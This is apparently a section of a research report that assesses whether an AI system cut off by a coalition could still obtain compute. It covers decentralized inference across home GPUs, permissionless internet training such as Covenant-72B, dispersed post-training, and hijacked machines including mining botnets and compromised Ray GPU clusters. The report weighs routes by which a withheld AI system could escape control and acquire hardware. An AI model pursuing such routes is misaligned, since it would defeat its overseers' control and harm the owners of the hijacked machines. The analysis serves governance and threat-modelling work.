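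To produce a token, the user's computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them to a machine that holds the model's first layers. That machine's output goes to one with the next few layers, and so on until the last layer. The final output returns to the user's computer, which picks the next token and repeats the process. Each token depends on the one before it, so the machines can't start work on a token until the previous one has been picked.

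The machines send each other surprisingly little data. The weights stay where they are, and each machine keeps its own working data for the conversation, so only the list for the newest token has to be sent. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, that list has 14,336 numbers, which Petals compresses to one byte each. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, enough to send 14 kilobytes in about 2 milliseconds. But even a short message might take 10 milliseconds to travel between two homes in the same region and 100 if an ocean lies between them, and a faster connection barely reduces that delay.

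Borzunov and colleagues tested this with BLOOM on three servers, each with one data-center GPU. With fast connections and almost no delay, the model produced about 1.7 tokens per second. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth barely changed the speed, but adding a 100-millisecond delay reduced it to about 1.2. When they divided the model among 12 smaller servers, the same delay cut the speed by more than half, to under 0.6, because each token had to pass through more servers. On 14 real machines in Europe and North America, most of them with gaming or workstation cards, the model produced about 0.8 tokens per second.

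Those results are from 2022. By 2023, Petals could produce up to about 6 tokens per second with Llama 2, a smaller model with 70 billion parameters.

Bandwidth does matter when the user sends a long text. Before BLOOM could answer a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the lists for all the tokens, about 143 megabytes, would have to pass through every machine. Each upload would take 19 seconds at 60 megabits per second. The machines can overlap much of the uploading by sending the text in pieces, but the delay would still be a nuisance for an AI agent, which spends much of its time reading files and web pages.

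More recent systems have not removed the delay. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divided models among three data-center GPUs on the public internet and got only 2.8 tokens per second by the ordinary method. The models in that comparison were apparently no bigger than 10 billion parameters, so the GPUs must have spent nearly all their time waiting. Toth and Oprisa's own design avoids this by producing a whole passage in each trip through the machines. It reached 24 tokens per second with a 51-billion-parameter model, but they timed it with random weights, so the output was meaningless. The design also works only for specially trained models, so a cut-off system with ordinary weights could not simply switch to it.

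Speculative decoding does work with ordinary models. A small model on the user's own computer guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip across the network. If each trip yields three usable tokens, the speed triples. Other projects choose work for which speed hardly matters. For example, the company Prime Intellect split models among distant machines in SYNTHETIC-2 to generate training data, a task in which nobody is waiting for any particular answer.

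### A 500-gigabyte model on gaming cards

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs at least 16 gaming cards of 32 gigabytes each to hold its 500 gigabytes of weights. That would leave less than one gigabyte per card for everything else, and Epoch AI allows about two per card for software alone. Layers are also awkward to split between cards. If the model has 60 layers of about 8.3 gigabytes each, a card can hold only three whole layers, so the model needs 20 cards.

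The time for each token is roughly:

seconds per token ≈ number of hops × delay per hop + weights read ÷ memory speed

With 16 cards in 16 homes, a token makes 16 hops, including the last one back to the start. At 50 milliseconds per hop, the hops take 0.8 seconds. An RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so reading all 500 gigabytes, one card after another, adds 0.28 seconds. The table gives the total for different delays per hop.

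| Delay per hop | Seconds per token, 16 cards | Seconds per token, 20 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 50 milliseconds | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1.88 | 2.28 |

A sparse model would read far less of its memory for each token, but it would still have to make every hop between cards. At 50 milliseconds per hop, a model split across 20 cards would take at least a second per token.

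For comparison, a server with eight H100s could generate about 50 tokens per second for a single conversation. An agent that needs 10,000 tokens to finish a task would take a little over three minutes on the server and about three and a half hours on the 20 home cards. The home cards would be far too slow for anything that requires quick reactions, such as breaking into a computer while somebody is defending it, but the delay would matter much less for slow work like writing software or planning.

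Total output looks better if the cards serve many conversations at once. With only one, each of the 20 cards spends about 14 milliseconds of every 1.28 seconds reading its weights and the rest waiting, when it could be working on others. With 64 conversations in progress, the cards would together produce about 50 tokens per second, although each conversation would still get less than one per second. Memory then sets the limit, because the 20 cards have only about 97 gigabytes left after the weights and software. By Epoch AI's estimate for a smaller model, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes, so only 13 of that length would fit. To fit all 64, each would have to be around 1,600 tokens.

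Home computers also join and leave the network. If each machine has a 5 percent chance of dropping out in a given hour, a chain of 20 has a 36 percent chance of lasting the hour without losing one. Petals can recover by sending the conversation's earlier data to a replacement if another volunteer already has the same layers loaded. A dependable copy therefore needs more than the minimum number of machines, perhaps twice as many. Each owner would have to download part of the cut-off system's weights, and a coalition could target the source of those downloads more easily than the homes.

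### Models that fit on one card

A model small enough to run on a single gaming card avoids these problems. AI Signal (2026), a newsletter, relays one user's report of running a 35-billion-parameter sparse model at more than 80 tokens per second on a card with only 12 gigabytes of memory. That is about 100 times as fast as the chain of 20 cards, and it needs no one else's cooperation.

But small models are less capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It considered models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, all at 4 bits per parameter. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index of benchmarks, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the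 better of two models' answers.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and its memory estimate allows for only 8,000 tokens of text, while some models write 20,000 in a single answer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and Epoch AI has not published a newer one for home hardware. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of work on open models of every size, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind. Most of the leading open models are far too big for a gaming card, so the ones that fit are presumably further behind.

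A cut-off system could not shrink itself to take advantage of this. Fitting a trillion parameters into 32 gigabytes would mean storing each one in about a quarter of a bit, which would ruin the model. The system could train a smaller model to imitate itself, but the result would be a different and weaker system, and training it would also take compute.

The lag matters more for how long withholding would be useful. A coalition might keep one dangerous system off nearly all suitable hardware, but it could not take back 200 million gaming GPUs, which will keep working for years even if Nvidia never sells another. If the lag stays at about a year, then by around the end of 2027 a gaming computer will be able to run a model as capable as the best models of late 2026, unless developers stop publishing the weights of models that good.

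## Training by strangers over the internet: Covenant-72B

Bandwidth is the main problem when home computers train a model together, whereas delay is the main problem when they run one together. In ordinary training, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the text. After every batch, each machine calculates how it would change every parameter, the machines average these proposed changes, and all the copies apply the result. This creates more traffic than a home connection can carry, though a data center's internal network can handle it.

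Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an openly published Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one set of changes and receiving another over a 60-megabit-per-second connection takes about eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 required about 235,000 of these exchanges, so doing it this way would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training can eliminate most of that time. If the machines worked alone for 500 batches between exchanges, the 5,000 years would shrink to 10. If each message were also 146 times smaller, the 10 years would shrink to 25 days. Both techniques make training somewhat less effective, and nobody has combined savings that large on a model of this size. But by March 2026, a group of strangers had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using messages 146 times smaller and 30 batches between exchanges.

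Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that policy debates often confuse two uses of these methods. A large company can use them to link its own data centers, and a community can use them to pool many people's machines. A coalition that included the large companies would already control their data centers, so of the two uses, only community training could weaken withholding.

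### How low-communication training works

The method behind the 72-billion-parameter model is SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed from an earlier Google DeepMind method called DiLoCo. Training proceeds in rounds. Every node starts a round with the same weights, θ. Node r trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own text, which leaves it with slightly different weights, θᵣ. It then calculates the difference:

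dᵣ = θ − θᵣ

This difference contains one number for every parameter, far too many to send. The node adds it to eᵣ, a running record of what it left unsent in earlier rounds, after multiplying that record by β, a number slightly below 1. An operation called Top-k keeps only the k largest numbers in each block of the result, ignoring their signs, and Q rounds those to a few bits each. What remains is the message:

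sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ + dᵣ))

The node sends sᵣ and records everything it left out, including the rounding errors:

eᵣ ← β eᵣ + dᵣ − sᵣ

Finally, each node downloads the messages from all R nodes, averages them, and changes the shared weights by that average times a step size, α:

θ ← θ − α (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

All the nodes now have identical weights again and can start the next round.

The record of unsent changes is known as error feedback. Without it, a parameter that needed a small change in the same direction every round might never change, because larger changes to other parameters would always be sent instead. With β at 0.95, a parameter whose difference is 1 unit every round builds up a backlog that approaches 20 units, and at some point the backlog will probably be large enough to send.

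Sarfi and colleagues tested this on models with 512 million parameters, using eight nodes and 10 billion tokens. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 after 2,445 exchanges of about a gigabyte each, while SparseLoCo reached 2.70 after 163 exchanges of 17 megabytes each. With SparseLoCo, each node sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run instead of 2,500, and the loss was almost the same.

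In the tests, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98 when the nodes sent randomly chosen entries instead of the largest ones. Rounding each number to two bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to one bit ruined the model. DiLoCo uses a technique called momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones, and its loss rises from 2.76 to 2.87 without it. SparseLoCo has no separate momentum, but Sarfi and colleagues think its error feedback has much the same effect, because the backlog of unsent changes acts like momentum as well as recovering lost information.

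### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI, the company where several of SparseLoCo's developers work, used the method to train Covenant-72B and published the model in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the largest of its kind that anyone could join without permission. Participants found each other and were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets" that each set a task and reward useful work with digital tokens. Covenant AI's training subnet, number 3, was called Templar.

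The model has 72.7 billion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text. By the usual formula, the run took:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 1/250 of the computation needed to train the dense trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could do it in about seven minutes at the same 40 percent of rated speed.

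In each round, every node trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged its changes to the model with the other nodes. Each node sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072. This 146-fold compression cut a node's message from 290 gigabytes to about 2.

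Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5 percent of their time training. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with invited participants. Its nodes spent more than 8 minutes synchronizing after every 38 minutes of training.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 500 megabits per second, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other nodes would take about ten minutes. The figures would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. If the speeds are in megabits and none of the transfer overlapped with training, the GPUs would have been busy less than two-thirds of the time. The method would still work at that rate, but the efficiency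 figure probably applies to faster connections than most homes have.

Up to 20 nodes could contribute to each round, and an average of 16.9 did. At least 70 different participants contributed at some point. The amount of text each node processed per step implies a run of about 5,500 rounds, which would have taken roughly 80 days without interruptions. Participation fell short of the plan partway through, so Covenant AI had to extend the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

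Open participation means that some nodes will be faulty, lazy or hostile, so a scoring system called Gauntlet selected which nodes' work to use. A program called the validator measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a node's proposed update. It also checked whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that node than on other text. If it didn't, the node had probably copied another node's work, and its score went down. Nodes also had to pass quick checks that they were online and up to date, and the system scaled their updates so that no single one could dominate the average. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round, and Gauntlet accepted work from about 17, partly because the designers wanted spare nodes ready to replace any that left.

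### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with five other models under the same test conditions, and the table below gives the results for three of them. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in its own data centers and released it in July 2023. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet and let only approved participants join. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

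| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

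Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored slightly higher than that, and Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B was the first model trained over the internet to reach a useful level on this test, and it roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the training compute.

The comparison with Meta's model somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because public collections of training text improved a good deal after 2023. A fairer comparison is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the research project LLM360 trained in an ordinary cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens. K2 scored 65.5 on MMLU and 82.9 on HellaSwag, about the same as Covenant-72B. K2's training text was different too, but the result suggests that low-communication training did little harm to Covenant-72B's performance at this scale.

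Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that Covenant-72B is about as capable as models from 2023 or 2024 (*ImportAI 449*, 2026). He also notes that its training run used about 160 chips, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of thousands. A cut-off AI system would gain nothing from a successor like this, because it would already be far more capable and anyone can download strong open models for free. Even the open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were only about a year behind the best models in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

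Covenant-72B is more important as evidence that strangers can train a large model together than for its size, which is no longer a record. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer on another Bittensor subnet demonstrated training of a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes. But such a demonstration takes much less work than a training run of a trillion tokens.

### What the run depended on

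Most of the nodes that trained Covenant-72B were probably in commercial data centers, where participants either rented them or had their own hardware installed. Every node needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center GPUs that are each more than twice as fast as an H100. The eight GPUs alone can draw about 8 kilowatts, and very few people keep such a machine at home. Some accounts still make it sound as if the model was trained on home computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), for example, describes a few dozen anonymous participants on home internet connections.

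The method requires such machines because every node holds the entire model. Standard training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1,160 gigabytes for this model. A server with eight H100s has too little memory, but one with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes. Even so, Covenant AI had to move some of the data in and out of GPU memory during each round. For a model with a trillion parameters, whether dense or sparse, each participant would need about 12 of the eight-B200 servers.

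In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz estimates that renting one Covenant node costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz works at Macrocosmos, which has a competing training system on Bittensor, and so has an interest in saying this, but the price is reasonable. At that price, the average of 24.4 active nodes would cost about $29,000 a day, four times what customers spent on all of Akash on its busiest reported day in May 2026. Eighty days would cost about $2.3 million. A trillion-parameter run with the same number of participants would cost 12 times as much per day and last far longer.

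Bittensor covered such costs by issuing new tokens, called TAO, so the money came from people who bought TAO, many of them presumably hoping its price would rise. A cut-off system could not count on this arrangement. It would have to pay participants itself, or persuade investors that a token connected with it would gain value even though the world's largest companies had called the system dangerous.

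The nodes also relied on one American internet company, Cloudflare, to exchange their changes. Each participant uploaded its changes to storage rented from Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them. This meant the nodes didn't have to connect to each other directly, and it gave the validator a convenient place to check their work. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would have stopped. The developers could have moved to another storage company, but any large provider would notice traffic of tens of gigabytes per node every 20 minutes.

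Cruz and his colleagues want to remove the need for large nodes by splitting the model among many single GPUs, much as Petals does for inference. In 2026 they trained a 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, on 48 A100s in five American data centers. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed the same GPUs would have reached in one place, and each GPU cost only $1.25 an hour. But Macrocosmos rented all the hardware itself and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At about 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

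An earlier version of the same system, which Macrocosmos opened to everyone in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and hostile participants. A coalition could exploit this weakness, since a permissionless training run has to admit the coalition's machines. Gauntlet gives some protection, though nobody has reported how well it withstands an attacker with a government's resources.

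### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The run also depended on the people in charge of Bittensor. On April 9, 2026, a month after the run succeeded, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a network that was supposed to have no owner. Three people jointly approve Bittensor's upgrades, and Dare claimed that Steeves in practice decided for all three. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

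Steeves did not address these claims in his first public responses. BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant AI's team sold about $10 million worth of TAO as it left. The token's price fell from about $338 to $253, cutting its total value by nearly $900 million, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. Some people who had worked on the training system moved to another company, OpenAgents, according to its *OAPN #3*.

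If Dare's account is right, one man could stop the payments that kept the machines running. A government could order him to stop them, at least if he lived in its jurisdiction. Even if Dare exaggerated, a disagreement between two people broke up the project that had organized dozens of strangers' hardware, which shows how fragile this source of compute is.

Steeves promised to replace it with something much larger. TAO Daily, a Bittensor community site, quotes him as saying that his new project, Teutonic, would train a model with a billion parameters in a week, one with 30 billion in a month, and then one with a trillion. In late April, BlockEden.xyz expected the trillion-parameter run to start in about four weeks.

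Teutonic had produced a much smaller model by August. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the model, which resulted from a competition that ran from June 2 to August 10. It has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in its name. TAO Daily had also reported a plan for a 24-billion-parameter model, but Teutonic does not seem to have produced one by then. The next model in the series, Teutonic-II, was to have 110 billion parameters, with only about 7.3 billion active for each token. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description that greyAll posted in August, shows that training had not begun and the weights were still random numbers.

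The small model nevertheless scores higher than Covenant-72B on most tests. Dendrite Holdings reports that it scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B, and averaged 62.3 percent over 11 tests, against 57.6. Dendrite Holdings does not identify the small model's training text or say whether anyone checked it for the test questions, so their presence may have inflated the scores. Some of the advantage is probably real, though, because developers have learned to make small models much more capable since 2023.

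Teutonic also does not pool computing power as Covenant-72B did. Participants take the current best model, improve it on their own hardware by any method they like, and submit the result. If the submission predicts a fresh sample of text better by a set margin, it becomes the new best model and its owner collects the rewards. Teutonic held 2,163 of these contests, and the best model changed 203 times. The procedure needs no fast connections and accepts any type of GPU, but each improvement comes from one participant working alone, so the model can be no larger than a single participant can train.

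### How far training over the internet could grow

In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still training, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs of any kind were growing fivefold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

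The most recent runs suggest slower growth. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much and finished around 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Two runs don't establish a trend, but the 20-fold rate started from very small experiments and would be hard to sustain when runs cost millions of dollars.

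Epoch AI doubts that these projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough hardware. It thinks the technical problems are probably solvable. More compression would allow larger models, and nodes could send one part of their changes while continuing to train on the rest. Epoch AI therefore looked at how much computing power other networks of independent owners had assembled, from Folding@home at its peak to Bitcoin, and concluded that the largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

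The upper figure is based on the Bitcoin network, whose miners compete to solve numerical puzzles for new coins. Epoch AI took the cost per unit of mining capacity from the accounts of IREN, a publicly traded mining company, and multiplied it by the network's total capacity. This put the cost of the network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. The same sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

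Bitcoin's machines are useless for this purpose because their chips can do little except solve the puzzles. The comparison shows only how much investment a token can attract when people value it highly enough. Bittensor is small by that standard. If a fall of about 25 percent erased nearly $900 million, all the TAO in circulation was worth about $3.6 billion beforehand, an eighth of what Bitcoin's equipment cost. As with the GPU marketplaces, some of the capacity belongs to businesses, such as IREN, that a government could order to stop.

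Epoch AI's starting point is also uncertain. It puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make it more than 4,000 times slower. The range of 30 to 3,000 fits the lower speed, so it is probably sound. At the lower speed, the dense trillion-parameter run would take about 55 years, and the sparse version almost three.

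Using 3,000 times the hardware would also produce less than 3,000 times the useful training. Epoch AI calculates from published DiLoCo experiments that going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model. SparseLoCo reduces this inefficiency but doesn't eliminate it. When Sarfi and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 8 to 32, with 50 local steps per round, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 to 2.88 and DiLoCo's from 2.81 to 2.93, while the loss from ordinary training stayed at 2.69.

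Epoch AI's most optimistic suggestion is that some existing AI chips sit idle for long periods and could join such a network. This was more plausible in 2025 than after the GPU shortage of early 2026, when owners could rent out nearly all their chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors international limits on AI, simulated dispersed training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). It found such training feasible, but the cost rises steeply, reaching billions of dollars near the frontier, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

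### Why post-training disperses more easily

A cut-off system already has its own weights, so it might improve them rather than pretrain a successor. Much of modern post-training is reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating attempts at problems for a program to score. The machines generating them don't need to communicate with each other. Each one needs a copy of the model and a list of problems, and it sends back text. An attempt of 20,000 tokens is less than a tenth of a megabyte.

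Nodes have to receive new weights as the model improves, but they can continue with a version that is a few updates old while the latest one downloads, and the training still works. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. About 80 percent of the computation could therefore be scattered across the internet.

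Sending out the weights is still slow. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes and would take 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Before it left Bittensor, Covenant AI found a way to shrink these downloads. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that only about 1 percent of a model's weights change in each step of reinforcement learning, so the nodes need to download only those.

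Dispersed post-training would be more realistic for a cut-off system than dispersed pretraining, if the system could get the right machines. Every node that generates attempts must be able to run the whole model. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, a good gaming card is enough. For a trillion-parameter model, each node would have to be a server with eight data-center GPUs or a slow chain of home computers. The machines that update the weights are harder to disperse, since standard methods would need about 200 H100s with fast connections between them for a trillion-parameter model. Prime Intellect chose to do its next and larger post-training run, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

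## Hijacked machines: mining malware and compromised GPU servers

Everyone who supplied hardware to Akash, Petals or Covenant-72B chose to do so, and most of them wanted payment. A hijacker needs neither the owner's consent nor money for rent. For more than a decade, criminals have been able to make money by hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. Their record is a rough guide to what hardware a cut-off AI system could hijack and how long it could keep it.

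### What mining on ordinary computers has earned

Cryptojacking is the covert use of someone else's machine to mine cryptocurrency. A single computer would almost never win new coins, so miners join a pool, which divides the guessing at each puzzle among its members and shares each reward according to how much guessing each has done. Criminals mostly mine Monero. Its puzzle requires memory as well as speed, so ordinary computers can still compete, whereas specialized chips have made them useless for mining Bitcoin.

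Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, traced pools' payments to 2,235 criminal campaigns between 2014 and 2019. The campaigns earned about 741,000 monero, worth some $58 million, which was more than 4 percent of all the Monero in circulation. One campaign earned $20 million of this, and the top ten earned more than all the others combined. About 90 percent earned less than 100 monero each, or roughly $8,000 at the average price. (The study's text gives 99 percent, but its table puts 2,013 of the 2,235 campaigns in this group.)

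At Akash's November 2026 price, $58 million would rent about 500 H100s for the same period of nearly five years. The true income was higher, since some pools do not publish their payments and the total leaves out browser mining, but it was still a small return for the whole criminal industry.

Each machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, earned very little. CoinDesk's *Botnet Infects Half a Million Servers to Mine Thousands of Monero* (2018) describes a botnet of more than half a million machines that had mined at most $3.6 million, or about $7 per machine. Another, described in CoinDesk's *Newly Discovered Botnet Infected Up to 5,000 Computers With a Monero Miner* (2020), may have earned $5,000 in four months, enough to rent one server with eight H100s for nine and a half days.

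A cut-off AI system might therefore find ordinary computers more useful as a source of money than as a place to run. Most have no powerful GPU, and the rest have the same memory limits and slow connections as volunteers' gaming computers. But the money would help only if someone agreed to rent better hardware to the system.

About 63 percent of the campaigns also lasted less than a year, although eight of the 15 that mined the most ran for about four years. Monero's developers changed the puzzle three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and miners had to install new software each time. Only 28 percent of the campaigns were active after the first change, 11 percent after the second and 3.5 percent after the third. Many campaigns would have ended anyway, but Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil think the changes worked as an accidental countermeasure. Many operators apparently could not or did not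 bother to update one small program on the machines they had taken over.

Some mining botnets in 2026 are much smaller than the 2018 one but have better machines. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that one operator took over more than 3,400 servers between April and October, many of them running AI services, and used them to mine and to look for more victims. *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files* describes a botnet of almost the same size. Its operator had been active for at least five months and was also mining on their own computer, which suggests that the business was not very lucrative. *Wormable XMRig Campaign Uses BYOVD Exploit and Time-Based Logic Bomb* (The Hacker News, 2026) mentions a campaign that sought machines of high mining value rather than a large number of machines.

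Some AI services only forward requests to a model hosted elsewhere, so a server can run them without a GPU. The 3,400 servers may therefore have been more useful for stealing access to other companies' models than for running a model.

### Botnets of routers and television boxes

The largest botnets consist of cheap household devices. BadBox 2.0 had more than 10 million, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four others, which together had more than 3 million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech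 Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google and its partners expected this to also cut the botnet's operators off from over 10 million other devices.

The operators of these botnets hardly used the devices' processors. They flooded websites with traffic, faked clicks on advertisements and resold the owners' internet connections to people who wanted to hide where their traffic came from. For Kimwolf, one of the four botnets in the March operation, more than 96 percent of commands turned devices into such relays, according to ThaiCERT's *New "Kimwolf" Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs*. The devices' computing power was probably not worth much, since otherwise somebody would have sold it too.

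The number of infected devices is uncertain. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that its researchers, who had taken over one of the botnet's control addresses, saw connections from about 1.36 million internet addresses on December 3, 2025, and 1.83 million the next day. Home internet addresses change, and people switch off their boxes at night, so neither figure gives the number of devices. XLab estimates that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices.

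After several takedowns, the number of devices XLab could see each day fell to about 200,000, partly because the operators moved devices to other control servers. In March, after those takedowns, the four botnets still had over 3 million devices between them.

### A million boxes compared with 300 servers

Even a botnet of a million devices can consist of weak computers. The Kimwolf botnet included the X96Q, a television box that sells for about $20. CNX Software's *X96Q Android 10 TV Box Shows Up with Allwinner H313 Quad-core Cortex-A53* lists four 1.35 GHz processor cores, one or two gigabytes of memory and a 100-megabit network port. When AndroidPCtv tested the two-gigabyte version, only one gigabyte was free.

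A million of these boxes could easily overwhelm a website. XLab puts Kimwolf's attack capacity at nearly 30 terabits per second, or about 17 megabits per second for each of 1.8 million devices. At that rate, a million boxes would send 17 terabits per second. They would not need to exchange data with each other, and it would hardly matter if some switched off during the attack.

Their combined computing power is far less impressive. If each core does eight operations per cycle, which is about the most a core of this type can manage, then:

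4 cores × 1.35 billion cycles × 8 operations ≈ 43 billion FLOP/s per box

A million boxes would reach 4.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is the rated 16-bit speed of about 44 H100s, which would rent for $120 an hour on Akash. The boxes also have a small graphics chip, but even if it doubled their speed, a million of them would still match fewer than 100 H100s.

Their million gigabytes of free memory could hold 2,000 copies of a model with 500 gigabytes of weights, such as the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, but each copy would be slow because it would be spread across at least 500 boxes. If the boxes took turns, with a 50-millisecond delay between one and the next, each token would spend 25 seconds in transit. Reading the weights would take another 100 seconds, assuming each box reads its memory at 5 gigabytes per second.

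A better arrangement would let the boxes that share a layer work at the same time. With 60 layers, nine boxes per layer and two data exchanges per layer, generating a token would take about 17 seconds. One server with eight H100s generates one in a fiftieth of a second. If 5 percent of the boxes dropped out every hour, each copy of the model would lose a box about every two minutes.

| | A million television boxes | 300 servers with eight H100s each |
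|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, in H100s | about 44 | 2,400 |
| Memory | 1,000,000 gigabytes free | 192,000 gigabytes |
| Copies of a 500-gigabyte model | 2,000, in theory | 300 |
| Machines needed per copy | 500 or more | 1 |
| Time per token in one conversation | 17 to 125 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The 2,000 copies are unrealistic because they leave no memory for conversations or for the program that runs the model. A single box could run a model of perhaps a billion parameters, but so could an ordinary phone. ThaiCERT points out that television boxes have more processing power than the routers and cameras that earlier botnets relied on, so most other devices in these botnets would do even worse.

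### The ShadowRay campaigns

GPU servers are a much more serious concern. Many companies use Ray, an open-source program, to divide AI work among a cluster of connected machines. In 2024 the Israeli firm Oligo Security reported that criminals had taken over servers running Ray, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. According to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*, Oligo found hundreds of compromised GPU clusters, and intruders had held some machines for at least seven months. Oligo valued the machines and their computing power at nearly $1 billion.

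That sum is hard to convert into GPUs. Oligo later put the cloud price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. If the $1 billion were a year's rent for A100s alone at that price, it would cover around 30,000 of them. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, so this would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Oligo's estimate is probably much too high, because it covers everything in the clusters, including ordinary processors, and the intruders mined on only some of the GPUs. The firm also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to favor large figures.

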